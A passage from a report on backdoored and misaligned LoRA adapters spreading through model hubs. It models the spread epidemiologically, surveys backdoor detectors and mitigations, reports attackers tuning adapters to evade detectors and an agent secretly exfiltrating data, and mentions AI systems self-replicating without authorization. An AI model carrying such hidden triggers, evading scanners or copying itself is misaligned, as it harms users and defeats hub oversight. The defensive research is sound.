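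The steepness also helps the hub. Suppose it removes every carrier early enough to halve the number of derivatives of each kind. R falls to 0.375, and the expected number of carriers that people build on falls to 1/0.625 = 1.6. Each now has an average of 1.9 infected quantized copies, which adds 3.04. Halving the output therefore cuts the total by 76%, from 19.2 to about 4.6, because the reduction applies again in every generation. If the hub removed only the original early and missed its descendants, the total would still be 1 + 1.9 + 0.375 × 19.2 = 10.1.

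### How realistic the inputs are

Assuming one fine-tune per carrier favors the attacker. In the family trees that Laufer and colleagues built, the average fine-tune had 0.21 recorded fine-tuned children. With a survival probability of 0.6, that gives an R of about 0.13 from fine-tunes alone and an average chain of 1.14 carriers, not counting quantized copies. The true figure is higher because many uploaders don't name the parent, but reuse would have to be several times more common than recorded for an average carrier to come near R = 0.75.

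The average is a poor guide to how far any particular file will spread. Suppose 99 carriers in every 100 have no descendants and the hundredth leaves 75 new carriers. R is still 0.75 and the expected total is still 4, but 99% of chains consist of one upload and the rest contain at least 76. Hubs look more like this than like a population in which everyone has one or two children. The formula also assumes that a carrier's number of descendants doesn't depend on its parent's. A fine-tune of a popular model probably attracts more attention than a fine-tune of an obscure one, so large chains may grow larger than the formula predicts.

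If R is above 1, the expected number of carriers grows with each generation, although spread from a single upload may still die out. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability that an outbreak dies out by chance as 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of initial cases. At R = 1.25, that probability is 80% for one initial carrier and 11% for ten independent ones. On a hub, growth would slow as people moved to newer base models.

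Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to assumptions. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies an epidemic model to a different problem, the contamination of AI models by machine-generated training data. The reproduction number, R, is 1.10 in its optimistic scenario, where growth is slow and marginal, and 6.63 in its pessimistic one, where contamination rises quickly to a high level. An R for hidden behavior on hubs would be at least as uncertain, because nobody has traced a real carrier's descendants and tested them.

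### Repeated uploads

A chain with R below 1 always ends, but another upload can start a new one. Epidemiologists know this pattern from infections that pass from animals to people and spread only a little further. *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* describes them as "stuttering chains" and gives Nipah virus and some kinds of bird flu as examples. The total number of cases depends on how often the infection enters from outside. According to *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, if λ is the rate of new introductions, each one leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, so the expected rate of cases is

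λ/(1 − R)

If uploaders add ten new carriers to a hub every month and each behaves as in the worked example, one month's uploads eventually lead to 40 carriers that people can build on and 152 quantized copies. A year's uploads lead to 2,304 carriers and copies in total, even though every chain dies out. The uploaders need not be working together or even be malicious, since careless training by many unconnected people could supply misaligned dispositions at a steady rate.

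The word "dies" is also misleading here, because when a chain of models ends, people stop making new carriers but the old files still work. They stay available until someone removes them, and a user may find one years later. In an outbreak of a short-lived infection, by contrast, the patients recover or die and stop being infectious. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models something closer to an ordinary infection, in which harmful instructions pass between AI agents through the text of their conversations. An affected session can recover, whereas a model's weights don't recover unless someone retrains or replaces them.

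The formula doesn't include the size of the hub, so doubling the hub while λ and R stay the same doesn't change the number of carriers, although each user is less likely to meet one. Gilestro found a related pattern in a model of learners that train mostly on their predecessors' output. Adding one real example per generation preserved two-thirds of the original diversity, and adding ten preserved 95%, however large the rest of the training set was. Gilestro compares this with an experiment in which about 250 documents planted a rare behavior in language models of very different sizes. The largest model had seen twenty times more data than the smallest but needed no more planted documents.

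Reducing copying helps more when R is high. At R = 0.75, halving R cuts the number of carriers that people build on from 4 to 1.6 for each upload. At the R of 0.13 suggested by recorded fine-tuning, halving R cuts that number only from about 1.14 to 1.07. Halving the number of new carriers halves the total in both cases. If most real carriers have few descendants, nearly all of the harm comes from the first upload and its direct copies.

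### Where the analogy breaks down

Some plasmids carry the genes for their own transfer, but an adapter can't upload or attach itself and spreads because people choose it. An adapter is therefore more like a plasmid that cannot transfer itself but carries a useful gene, except that people can combine adapters deliberately. Unlike bacteria, people can also respond to a warning, a bad review or a better alternative, so R may fall suddenly when news of a hidden behavior gets out.

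AI agents weaken this contrast somewhat. They already create many of the hub's new repositories, and an agent that picks adapters by benchmark score may ignore a warning that a person would read. But creating a repository on someone's instructions is still far from an adapter spreading on its own.

People can also spread things that are bad for them. In *Ancestral lineages under horizontal trait transfer*, Deangeli Bravo (2026) models a trait that has no benefit and raises the risk of death. When two individuals meet, the one with less of the trait can adopt the other's higher level. Examples include plasmids that reduce their hosts' fitness and social habits such as binge drinking. In the simulations, such traits can persist through transfer, but if they vary only in small steps, the individuals alive at the end probably descend from ancestors with little of the trait. An adapter with obvious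 harms and no useful skill would need similar imitation to spread, perhaps because false popularity attracted users, but a useful adapter with hidden harms would not.

Bacteria make occasional errors when they copy DNA, so over many generations a plasmid can evolve to transfer faster or harm its host less. Downloading an adapter makes an exact copy, so the adapter doesn't get better at spreading, even after a million downloads. It changes only when someone trains, merges or quantizes it, and most people who do this are trying to improve the advertised skill. They could still help a backdoor by accident. If a merge lowers a backdoored model's score and someone trains the model a little more to restore it, the backdoor may survive in a model that people now find more attractive. San Millan and colleagues saw a similar result when bacteria adapted to their plasmid, which stopped harming them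 but remained.

Compatibility also limits adapters more than plasmids. Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from quite different lineages, but most adapters work only with one base model and its close relatives. For a given backdoor, γN* therefore includes only people who use that model family. Their number falls when a better base model comes out, whereas Stewart and Levin's N* stays constant. Within a family, how far two models have diverged seems to matter less than what they have learned. Gilestro found that trained networks could no longer be merged when they had learned conflicting conventions, but could when they had only drifted apart. Two adapters that assign opposite meanings to the same label would conflict in this way.

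Finally, a hub can delete a file for everyone who has not yet downloaded it. Doctors cannot do this with a resistance plasmid and can only reduce its spread indirectly, by treating patients and using fewer antibiotics. Deletion can bring R for the hub's copy close to zero within minutes, but private copies and copies on other sites remain, such as the copy of a poisoned model on Ollama.

### Is AI being bred, or evolving?

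All of these differences except the last bear on a wider dispute about whether AI systems could evolve beyond human control. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection favors AI over humans. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that people breed AI systems much as they breed domestic animals. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the journal PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Darwinian evolution requires that something copies itself or is copied, that the copies inherit its traits with some variation, and that some variants leave more copies than others.

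They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide which variants are good and control which ones reproduce, as farmers do with livestock. In the ecosystem scenario, whatever copies itself most successfully spreads, and people lose control. Cheating, parasitism and deception then evolve even in very simple systems. The best-known example is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which small programs competed for computer memory. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, some programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbors' copying instructions instead of their own. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by parasites that exploited the first parasites.

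The paper makes the comparison with bacteria when explaining why AI could evolve faster than living things. The Brighter Side of News reports that it lists adapters, merges and inherited weights among the ways to preserve and recombine useful changes, and likens this borrowing to horizontal gene transfer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* takes the comparison further, describing a language model that works out what abilities it needs to survive and finds the code for them. People already combine adapters on hubs every day, but that is quite different from a model choosing its own additions in order to spread, and it is weak evidence that such a model is near.

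Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control can backfire. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any incomplete attempt to control reproduction favors traits that escape it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose a hub has 90 carriers with crude backdoors and 10 with subtle ones, and a scanner removes 95% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The subtle share rises from 10% to 67%, but the immediate danger falls because the expected number of carriers drops from 100 to 13.5. The scan backfires only if the survivors, or attackers who learn from them, later produce more new carriers than the scan removed.

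In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that AI is still domesticated because developers, regulators and customers select systems for being helpful and obedient, the opposite of the selfishness that blind evolution tends to produce. Boudry makes the same point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code and keeps versions based on their scores on programming tests that people chose.

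Müller and colleagues criticized Boudry and Friederich's original version of this argument. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that nobody has central control over openly published weights. The weights are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds through many separate decisions, often without a plan. If users want different things, their choices are also less likely to converge on one kind of dangerous AI. On this view, an attacker who develops a harmful model is a breeder with bad intentions, and the harm comes from the attacker's aims, not from evolution.

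Boudry's account fits today's hubs better, because people decide which adapters to train, merge and download, and attackers design their backdoors. But domestication can also spread traits that breeders don't want. Pedigree dogs have inherited diseases because breeders chose animals for their looks and the genes for disease came with them. Hidden behaviors could spread through a hub in the same way, when people choose adapters for other traits, even if nothing in the behaviors promotes their own copying.

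*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a PNAS response to a condensed version of Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?*, argues that people who breed complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behavior, and that such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Selection can therefore go wrong even under full human control. The evidence on backdoored adapters fits this argument, since their ordinary test scores give no warning. The argument applies even if adapters aren't evolving in the stronger sense.

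They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit instruction, or made unauthorized copies by exploiting flaws in other machines. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They want regulation before the evidence is complete because some experts believe the outcome could include the collapse of society. Boudry doubts that such an outcome is close and compares self-copying AI with computer viruses, which defenders have kept in check for decades. Both sides agree that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports banning it. They disagree mainly about how near it is. The known cases on public hubs provide little evidence about that, because none involved a model spreading copies of itself.

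### Thresholds that someone could check

The distinction between breeding and an uncontrolled ecosystem is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which one describes a given system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties of an AI system and its surroundings. Their proposal is meant for autonomous agents, but the same properties can be assessed for a public hub.

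| Property | On a public hub in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creates new instances without human help | Rarely known; people or agents acting for them upload the files |
| Passes on traits that persist | Yes, through weights, templates and training data |
| Produces variation | Yes, through fine-tuning, merging and quantization |
| Faces selection | Yes, through benchmark scores, downloads and recommendations |
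| Can act on the outside world | Only through the program that runs the model |

A hub clearly has three of the five, and the most important one it lacks is the first. If agents began to choose, modify and republish models without anyone's approval, the process would move toward the ecosystem scenario even if no model tried to copy itself.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for adapters, merges, prompts and memories, and to base release decisions on fixed limits. These limits include bans on an AI acquiring its own cloud computing and on unsupervised deployment. These pass-or-fail rules don't set a numerical threshold at which a growing family of models becomes dangerous, and a merge with an ordinary backdoor could meet most of them.

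R would be a more useful number for hidden behavior, because it combines reuse with survival and has a natural threshold at 1. To estimate it, researchers would need to find a carrier's published derivatives and test each one for the behavior. They could practice on a harmless quirk or on a change that uploaders disclose, such as the removal of refusals in "uncensored" models. An estimate from uncensored models would probably be too high for a backdoor, since people build on those models because they want that change.

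## Can a hidden behavior be detected before anyone is harmed?

Hub operators who want to stop carriers before anyone downloads them don't know which files to suspect or what to test for. Researchers have tried scanning files for programs, looking for statistical signs in the weights, running the model on likely triggers, and comparing its internal activity with the base model's. Several of these methods made no errors in the researchers' own tests. But those tests were small and mostly used backdoors that the same researchers had built, so they are a poor guide to performance on a hub where carriers are rare and unfamiliar.

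### Scanning files for programs

A file scanner checks for known malware, dangerous file formats and suspicious instructions, and uses little enough compute to run on every upload. A backdoored safetensors adapter will pass such a scan because its hidden behavior is in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first line of defense against tampering with a model's code, and treats behavior stored in the weights as a separate problem.

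Nobody appears to have published error rates for these scanners on a common test set. The incidents of 2026 show only that the scanners sometimes fail at the task they were built for. In the cryptocurrency-mining campaign, two scanners cleared the most popular fake.

### Looking for signs in the weights

If training a backdoor leaves a consistent pattern in an adapter's matrices, a detector could find the backdoor without running the model or knowing the trigger. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to classify adapters as clean or backdoored. Its input is the full correction BA for the query and value matrices of every layer. For Llama 2 7B, that means 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about a billion numbers.

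The researchers built 13,300 adapters to train and test the network. When trained on adapters with the same kind of backdoor, the network correctly classified 98–100% of new adapters on seven base models. With only 100 training adapters, it still reached 97%. But the network accepts matrices of only one size, so a base model with different dimensions needs a new network and a new set of labeled adapters.

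Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced the input to 20 numbers. A rank-r correction ΔW is a sum of r simple patterns, and the strengths of those patterns are its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The detector calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
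- the overall size of the correction, √(Σσᵢ²)
- the share of the strongest pattern, E = σ₁/Σσᵢ
- the entropy, H = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ with πᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, which is high when the strength is spread evenly
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

If sixteen patterns are equally strong, E is 1/16 and H is ln 16, or about 2.77. If one pattern is fifteen times as strong as each of the others, E rises to 0.5 and H falls to about 2.05. A simple link between a trigger and a fixed response might look more like the second case, because a few strong patterns can produce it. The detector converts a weighted sum of the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

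For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no errors in any family. The test was easy because the new backdoors had the same two triggers as those used for calibration. The adapters also modified only one layer, unlike most adapters on hubs. The detector ignores the feed-forward matrices, where Lelle and Liu's team each located most of the backdoor in their own adapters.

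Lelle calculated similar statistics for the adapters that filter prompt injections and found nearly the opposite pattern. The size of the correction was the best clue, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found it the weakest when used alone. The concentration of strength in a few patterns was often little better than guessing. The variation in size across an adapter's 196 corrected matrices was enough alone to separate all 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones, but the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

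Researchers often summarize such results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen carrier scores higher than a randomly chosen clean adapter. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The variation in size had an AUC of 1.00 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but 0.65 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B. On the Llama model, the average size separated carriers from clean adapters perfectly.

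The detector also failed when only the adapter's rank changed. The threshold that worked at rank 16 caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Since the configuration file lists the rank, a hub could keep a separate threshold for each combination of base model and rank, but it would need clean and backdoored examples to calibrate each one.

### Trying likely triggers

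Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter. It puts about 20 different openings in front of each injection in a test set and records r_p, the share of injections that the adapter lets through after opening p. It then calculates two scores:

gap = max(r_p) − mean(r_p)

average = mean(r_p)

A narrow backdoor gives a large gap because one opening works much better than the rest. A broad one raises the average.

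Each score detected all 30 backdoored adapters when the list contained other RFC citations but not the trigger. When Lelle removed every RFC citation from the list, the gap detected 25 and the average detected 26. The missed adapters had backdoors that worked only some of the time. The four clean adapters could not have raised false alarms, because Lelle had set each threshold to the highest score among them.

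Transfer to other models is better evidence. With the threshold unchanged, the detector flagged all six backdoored adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and passed the one clean adapter. It also worked on a set of four adapters for Llama 3.2 1B. The weight-based detector needed recalibration in both cases, probably because the size of a weight change depends on the model's dimensions and the training setup, while r_p is a share of answers and means the same thing on any model.

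The drawback of this portability is that someone has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like. When the list contained nothing similar to the longer trigger, which imitated an administrator's authorization, the gap did not reveal it at all. The detector also needs a clear definition of a bad answer. For a filter, a bad answer is one that lets an injection through, but a general assistant can go wrong in thousands of ways.

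An agent's replies may not reveal its harmful behavior. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that, when triggered, calls a tool that sends data to an outsider while giving the user the same reply it would give without the trigger. To detect this, a tester would have to record the agent's actions as well as its replies.

Twenty openings and 60 injections require 1,200 one-word answers from each adapter. The weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

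### Recovering the trigger from the model

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 tries to extract the trigger from the model itself, so it needs no list of likely triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models memorize their doctored training examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and generates 510 texts with different sampling settings. Often, some of these texts reproduce doctored examples, including the trigger. The scanner keeps fragments that recur across the texts and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

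It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and averages the following score:

γ · (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ · (unpredictability of the output) + ζ · (log-likelihood of the normal answer)

Here γ, δ and ζ are constants, and a low score is suspicious. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on other prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

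In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 whose backdoor always produced the same sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. In one of those five, the recovered phrase didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Many backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger, so a partial match is often enough for detection. The scanner missed models when the trigger didn't recur in the generated texts or when it ranked below the top ten candidates.

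Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their models, and neither did as well as its original paper had reported. Their own method could also do worse on other people's backdoors. The search requires no knowledge of the hidden behavior, but the last step needs a suitable measure of change. The team used similarity of wording for the fixed sentence, and for the code they used a program that finds security flaws. Detecting slightly wrong medical advice would need a different measure.

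*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts doubt on whether the method's first step works for triggers that are topics. Its test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner without running the later steps, which would have had almost no relevant text to analyze. Microsoft likewise states that the scanner works best on fixed responses and should be one defense among several.

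### Comparing internal activity

A backdoor has to change a model's internal states when it activates, even if the answer looks normal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies these changes in models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split internal states into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger.

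*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. The probes achieved an AUC above 0.99, even when the examples used to build them did not include the trigger. Such a probe could be used to block harmful answers in a running product, but it can't show that a file on a hub is safe, because it responds only when the backdoor activates and nobody at the hub knows how to activate it.

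A hub could instead compare the model with and without the adapter on ordinary prompts. If h is the internal state at some layer, the average difference is

d = mean[h(base model with adapter) − h(base model)]

Every useful adapter produces some difference, so the detector has to recognize which differences are suspicious. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) reports that backdoors distort the direction of these differences, and that the distortion is detectable without the trigger. The method uses this distortion to repair adapters and constructs a correction in less than 20 seconds. The repair experiments don't establish whether the distortion is a reliable enough sign for sorting thousands of unfamiliar adapters.

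Tools developed for the base model may also miss what an adapter adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that the features of adapted models lie in different directions from those of the base model. An auditor who reuses the base model's autoencoder could therefore miss some of the adapted model's features.

### Auditing for dispositions

A tester can look for a misaligned disposition by comparing an adapter's answers with those of a clean version. Paul (2026) did this for Llama 3.2 3B in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Ordinary adapters complied with 11.2% of 330 harmful requests on average, while adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6%, and longer training generally raised the rate.

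With 330 requests per adapter, the difference between two compliance rates has a standard error of about three percentage points. The 15-point gap is about five standard errors, so one audit of this length would usually detect it. Adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers complied 15.3% of the time. Their four-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to justify flagging a single adapter. Like the survey by Yoshida and colleagues, this audit measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it tends to cause harm without being asked.

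The choice of test and judge can badly distort the result. In a pilot study by Paul, 15 scenarios that measured flattery ranked the adapters almost backwards, with an AUC of 0.083. Later, an automatic safety classifier rated 99% of the answers from one group of adapters as unsafe. GPT-4o judged none of 300 such answers harmful, because the adapters had broken the model and it produced gibberish.

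Paul also tried to predict the disposition from the weights. A classifier separated ordinary adapters from altered ones without error, but the test included only 11 adapters. None of the ordinary adapters used the same training method as the altered ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the method instead of the harm. A fairer comparison used adapters trained by one method, some to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. Separation was again perfect, but with only five test adapters.

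### Unfamiliar attacks

When Paul applied a classifier calibrated on one training method to adapters made by another, its AUC was 0.00. It scored every new adapter as healthier than every altered adapter used in its calibration. The new adapters produced gibberish, so the result may be weak evidence about working ones. But Sun and colleagues saw the same complete reversal of scores with adapters whose training method adjusts the rank automatically.

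PEFTGuard was also tested on kinds of backdoor that it had not seen in training. The tests used four kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style. Training on each kind and testing on each of the others gave 12 combinations. Accuracy was exactly 50% in six of them, the same as guessing, 54–64% in five, and 95% in the remaining one.

Training a detector on three kinds of trigger with an improved method raised its accuracy on the fourth kind to 90–95%. This suggests that detectors should be trained on a wide variety of attacks. However, all four kinds of trigger come from published research, and criminals may use others.

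An attacker can also study the detector and adjust an adapter to evade it. Sun and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the detector's design and training data, and let the attacker adjust finished adapters to look clean. At a moderate strength of adjustment, 65% of the adapters passed as clean, ordinary accuracy didn't change, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time. The strongest adjustments did ruin the adapter, but Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion in general does so. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their detector, and leave open whether it would catch adapters from an attacker who does.

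### Rare carriers and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when carriers are rare. If a share π of adapters are carriers, the detector catches a share s of them (its sensitivity), and it wrongly flags a share f of clean adapters, then the share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 adapters, of which 10 are carriers, and the detector's sensitivity is 95%.

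| False-alarm rate | Clean adapters flagged | Carriers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hub can't simply delete every flagged adapter, because that would remove about a thousand clean adapters for every one with a hidden behavior. If each flag takes an hour to review, one reviewer would need about five working years to check them all. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the same reviewer would need under three weeks.

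No published test comes close to showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean adapters, the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value of f that satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Detector | Carriers caught | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each family | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
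| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Lelle, weights | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4, by design | Not tested |
| Lelle, gap score without related openings | 25 of 30 | 0 of 4, by design | Not tested |

To show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a detector would have to pass about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Nobody can certify that many as clean, but a hub can run the detector on a random sample of uploads instead. If carriers are as rare as in the example, nearly every flag in the sample is a false alarm, so the share flagged is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. Real uploads would also be a harder test than laboratory adapters, because people train them with many different methods, ranks and datasets.

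Running two detectors in sequence can reduce false alarms. If each has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, requiring both to flag an adapter lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the sensitivity to about 90%. The hub also has to run the more compute-intensive detector on only the 10,000 or so adapters that the first one flags. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both detectors may flag the same harmless but unusual adapter. Lelle's combined detector instead flags an adapter if either method does. That rule caught every backdoor in the 34-adapter set, but on a hub it would add the two methods' false alarms together.

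Detectors also differ in how easily a reviewer can check their results. A reviewer can type a recovered trigger into the model and confirm it in minutes, but a high score from the weights offers nothing to try. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a first trial with three backdoored and five clean models, in which its scanner labeled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them but no confirmed harmful action. That label fits the evidence, but a reviewer would still have to investigate the flagged models.

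False alarms are less of a problem when the behavior is more common. If careless training had given 1% of adapters a misaligned disposition, about half of the adapters flagged by an audit with the same 95% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate would have that disposition. A hub could then reasonably ask the creator of every flagged adapter for an explanation.

### Choosing what to screen

A hub could check every adapter, a random sample or only the most popular ones. The table compares these choices for the same million adapters and 10 carriers, using a check with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. It assumes that carriers are no more popular than other adapters and that downloads are as concentrated as on Hugging Face as a whole.

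| Adapters checked | Number | Clean adapters flagged | Expected carriers found | Share of downloads covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | 9.5 | 100% |
| Random 1.5% | 15,000 | About 150 | 0.14 | About 1.5% |
| Most downloaded 1.5% | 15,000 | About 150 | 0.14 | 99.2% |

Reviewers' time limits screening more than computing does. At one second each, checking the weights of a million adapters takes only 278 hours on a single processor core, plus the time to read about 35 terabytes if each is as large as the 35-megabyte adapter that Red Hat tested. If running an adapter on a list of likely triggers takes one minute on a graphics card, testing a million takes almost two years on one card or about a week on a hundred.

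Randomly sampling adapters is the right way to measure a detector's false-alarm rate or to estimate how common accidental dispositions are, but it is almost useless for finding the rare adapters that carry a hidden behavior.

Screening the most downloaded adapters finds no more carriers than screening the random sample, but it covers nearly all the use. These adapters are the best ones to run the slow tests on first, especially if the hub also counts the downloads of each adapter's descendants. Otherwise the hub could overlook files like the two Granite fine-tunes from which most of their family descends. Popularity can also change within hours, as it did for the fake Privacy Filter, so a hub would need to test a file when its downloads start to climb and again whenever its author replaces it.

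This approach misses targeted attacks, such as a backdoored security filter that never becomes popular enough for the hub to test. A low-compute scan of every adapter could catch some of them if the hub treated the result as a reason to look more closely rather than as a final judgment.

Detectors that examine weights need a separate adapter, which is hard to recover from a merged or quantized copy. Tests that run the model still apply to both kinds of copy, and quantized copies should come first because so many people use them.

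Components that each passed review have combined into an unsafe model, so the assembled model needs testing too. The hub can't test every combination in advance, since even 1,000 adapters for one base model form 499,500 pairs. A company that deploys a model uses only a few combinations and can test each with the template, tools and numerical precision that its customers will get.

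## What could stop or contain the spread?

No detector can yet show that a stranger's adapter is safe, so limiting the spread of hidden behaviors also requires measures that work on unexamined files. The table compares six measures that take effect before anyone is harmed.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Who must act | Cost to open sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing pickle files | Programs inside weights files | Scripts, chat templates, behavior in the weights | Hub | Authors must convert older models |
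| Fixed version identifiers | Later replacement of a file | Files that were harmful from the start | Whoever runs the model | None |
| Cryptographic signing | Impersonation and tampering | Harmful files signed by their real author | Publisher and user | Little, if voluntary |
| Uploader verification | Disposable accounts | Careless authors, stolen accounts | Hub | Less anonymity |
| Delayed promotion | Quick campaigns with fake popularity | Behavior that takes months to notice | Hub | New authors wait for an audience |
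| Testing and limited permissions | Harmful actions, some known triggers | Harmful text, unexpected triggers | Company that deploys the model | None |

### File formats and fixed versions

Hugging Face still accepts pickle files, although safetensors could replace them for most weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load models from people they trust and to rely on signed changes, and the hub lists the functions that each pickle file imports. A ban on pickle files would have kept out the LoRA-named files of May 2026. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so a ban would also remove some harmless uploads.

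Pinning protects a server from later changes to an adapter it fetches. The user records the approved file's digest, a 256-bit number calculated from its contents, and the server refuses any file with a different digest. Changing a single weight changes the digest, and finding another file with the same digest would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Red Hat recommends pinning every adapter and keeping the approved copy in a private registry, so that no server depends on a public repository when it starts.

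Pinning the whole repository would have protected anyone who installed a Mir2k model before its author replaced the harmless template. But a pinned server also keeps running a bad file after the author has corrected it or the hub has deleted it, so companies that pin files need some other way to hear about problems.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher uses a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. If H(file) is the file's digest, the publisher calculates

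signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

and anyone can then run

Verify(public key, H(file), signature)

A signature check succeeds only if the file is unchanged since it was signed and the signer had the private key. It doesn't test how the adapter behaves, so a backdoored adapter can pass.

Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that git, the version-control system behind the hub, lets anyone record a change under another person's name. The hub marks a change as "verified" if it carries a valid signature from a key on the uploader's account, and as "unverified" if it can't confirm the signature. Unsigned changes get no label.

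Signatures would be most valuable after an intrusion like the one in July, because an intruder who altered a popular model could not produce its author's signature. But users would need to get the author's public key from somewhere other than the hub. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's keys and learned that Hugging Face had no feature for finding them. A check on the user's own computer could therefore disagree with the website's label. If Hugging Face still has no such feature, most people can only trust that label, which an intruder who controlled the hub might be able to fake.

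A merge changes the weights, so the signatures on the original files don't match the merged file. The person who makes the merge can sign the new file and a list of what went into it. Red Hat recommends a signed record of who trained an adapter, on which base model and with what data, and notes that the signing tools exist but people don't yet use them for adapters. Such records would fill many of the gaps in hubs' model family trees. A dishonest author can sign a false record, but it stays tied to the author's key and gives others a reason to distrust everything else signed with that key.

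### Verified uploaders and delayed promotion

The attackers behind the fake Qwen2 models returned within days of the takedown. Requiring an identity document or a company's web domain for each account would have made it harder for them to return. Verification would not stop a well-meaning author from uploading a model trained on bad data, and it would drive away some hobbyists who publish under pseudonyms. A hub could reduce that loss by letting anyone upload but placing only verified authors' files on its trending lists.

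Delaying promotion is gentler still. Suppose people discover what is wrong with a harmful upload after T days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. Keeping new files off the trending list for D days then catches a share

1 − e^(−D/T)

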